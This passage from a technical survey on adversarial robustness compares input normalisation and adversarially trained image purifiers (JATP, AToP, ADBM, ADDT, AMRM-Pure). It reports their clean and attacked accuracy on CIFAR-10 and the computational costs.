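Bitton and colleagues recommend using normalisation against character tricks and retraining against changes in wording or meaning. When a new character trick appears, a developer can write one more function instead of collecting examples and retraining the model. The researchers didn't test retraining on the character tricks themselves, so their results don't show that normalising is more accurate than training against them. In some models, the standard text processing already does some of this normalising. On a test of whether one statement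 follows from another, invisible characters didn't change BERT's score of 53.8 but lowered the score of DeBERTa, a related model, from 65.0 to 36.2.

### Training a preprocessor against attacks on itself

A learned image preprocessor, unlike an exact normaliser, has no guarantee and can make a robust classifier worse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put several image-cleaning networks in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They attacked the whole system using projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

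| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 |
| APE-G | 82.54 | 27.35 |
| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 |
| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 |
| JATP (the new method) | 83.65 | 41.65 |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.45 | 43.89 |

The older preprocessors were trained to clean images made to fool the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the preprocessor can look for changes that it amplifies. In one measurement, the average distance between adversarial images and the originals rose from 7.51 before cleaning to 18.68 afterwards. The classifier had been trained to withstand small changes, but the preprocessor enlarged them.

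Zhou and colleagues first retrained two of the preprocessors on attacks against the whole system. This helped but didn't restore all the lost robustness. Their new method, JATP, also trains the preprocessor to be robust itself. Let $P$ be the preprocessor and let $h$ be the output of one of the classifier's internal layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Search for an altered image $z$, within the pixel limit, that moves $h(P(z))$ as far as possible from $h(P(x))$.
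2. Clean the altered image and measure how far $P(z)$ is from the original $x$.
3. Pass $P(z)$ to the classifier and measure how badly it predicts the correct label, with an extra penalty if $h(P(z))$ differs from $h(P(x))$. The penalty is larger for images that the classifier already finds difficult.
4. Adjust the preprocessor to reduce the losses from steps 2 and 3, and leave the classifier unchanged.

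JATP avoids most of the harm that the older preprocessors do, but it still lowers the classifier's accuracy under attack by 1.6 points, while raising clean accuracy by 1.3 points. For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the preprocessor together with a different classifier and then moved it to this one. This raised accuracy under attack by only 0.6 points, and the same preprocessor slightly lowered accuracy under this attack when used with classifiers from two other training methods. Someone who already has an adversarially trained classifier would therefore gain little from adding such a preprocessor, and would have to run another network on every image.

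### Adversarially trained purifiers

The results are better when the classifier has no robustness of its own. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, kept an ordinary classifier fixed and trained only the purifier in front of it. The system first damages the image at random, for instance by adding noise and hiding small patches. The purifier, a generative network, then fills in what is missing. The developer creates adversarial examples with the fast one-step method and adjusts the purifier to reduce

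$$L = L_{\text{restore}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{classify}}$$

The first term rewards realistic images that resemble the original, and the second rewards images that the classifier labels correctly. An ordinary purifier is trained only on the first term, so it may produce a realistic image of the wrong object.

On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57 to 72.85 per cent for one purifier and from 44.73 to 59.18 per cent for another. A second test by Lin and colleagues is more informative, because AutoAttack can be weak against randomised systems. They used projected gradient descent with averaged gradients on a smaller classifier and limited the attacker to a straight-line distance of 1. The table shows the results for 20 search steps.

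| Random damage before purifying | Clean accuracy, before / after training | Accuracy under attack, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches | 93.36 / 93.36 | 15.04 / 22.46 |
| Noise and hidden patches | 84.18 / 90.04 | 63.09 / 68.75 |
| Noise, then patches hidden in turn until the purifier has replaced every pixel | 75.98 / 80.02 | 26.17 / 41.60 |

Training the purifier helps in all three cases, but it can't make up for a poor choice of how to damage the image. If the system only hides patches, most of the attacker's changes remain in the visible parts, and the trained purifier still fails on more than three quarters of the images. Replacing every pixel removes more of the attack but also more of the image. Adding noise and hiding some patches works best of the three.

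Lin and colleagues also placed their purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which further raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. The method is also slow with diffusion models. Generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion purifier, but 62 seconds with the faster kind of generator they used in their main tests.

Newer methods nevertheless train diffusion purifiers on attacks. Unlike DiffPure's model, the one in *ADBM* learns to turn a noisy adversarial image directly into the clean original. ADDT, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, alternates between searching for pixel changes that mislead a fixed classifier and training the diffusion model to remove them. It also reshapes these changes to look more like the random noise that diffusion models normally learn from.

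AMRM-Pure, by Dou and colleagues, uses a model that hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the visible parts. Adversarial changes make this reconstruction worse, so the purifier adjusts the pixels until it improves, using gradient steps as the attacker does, but to lower the loss. Another version also trains the model with the classifier's loss. The researchers compared the purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 attack steps with gradients averaged over 20 random draws and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

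| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50 | 42.20 |
| ADBM | 91.90 | 47.70 |
| ADDT | 89.94 | 55.76 |
| AMRM-Pure, simple model | 88.57 | 40.53 |
| The same, trained with the classifier's loss | 90.09 | 45.15 |
| AMRM-Pure, diffusion model | 92.03 | 50.57 |
| The same, trained with the classifier's loss | 93.11 | 62.13 |

DiffPure and ADBM used a larger classifier than the others, so small differences between rows mean little. In AMRM-Pure, the extra training raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points for the simple model and 11.6 points for the diffusion model. Clean accuracy also rose.

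*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) describes a test of an earlier purifier that, like AMRM-Pure, adjusted each image with a gradient search. The purifier's developers had reported 51.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a one-step attack on the classifier without the purifier. Accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent under a new 1,000-step attack designed to mislead the classifier on every intermediate image, not just the final one. Dou and colleagues used exact gradients in a much stronger attack than the developers had used, but they did not use the new attack.

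The combination's benefit over adversarial training alone depends heavily on the purifier. An adversarially trained classifier of the same size, with a million extra training images, had a clean accuracy of 91.12 per cent and kept 63.35 per cent under AutoAttack. The simple AMRM-Pure model kept only 47.15 per cent under AutoAttack even after the extra training, so here the combination was worse than adversarial training alone. The diffusion version kept 62.13 per cent under the longer attack, which is a fairer test of a purifier than AutoAttack, where it kept 75.83 per cent. On the fairer test, it was about as robust as the adversarially trained classifier, and it was two points more accurate on clean images.

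The purifier is much slower in use. Dou and colleagues measured about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images on an A40 GPU, compared with 12 seconds for DiffPure. On ImageNet, their purifier took 63 seconds per batch and DiffPure took 82.
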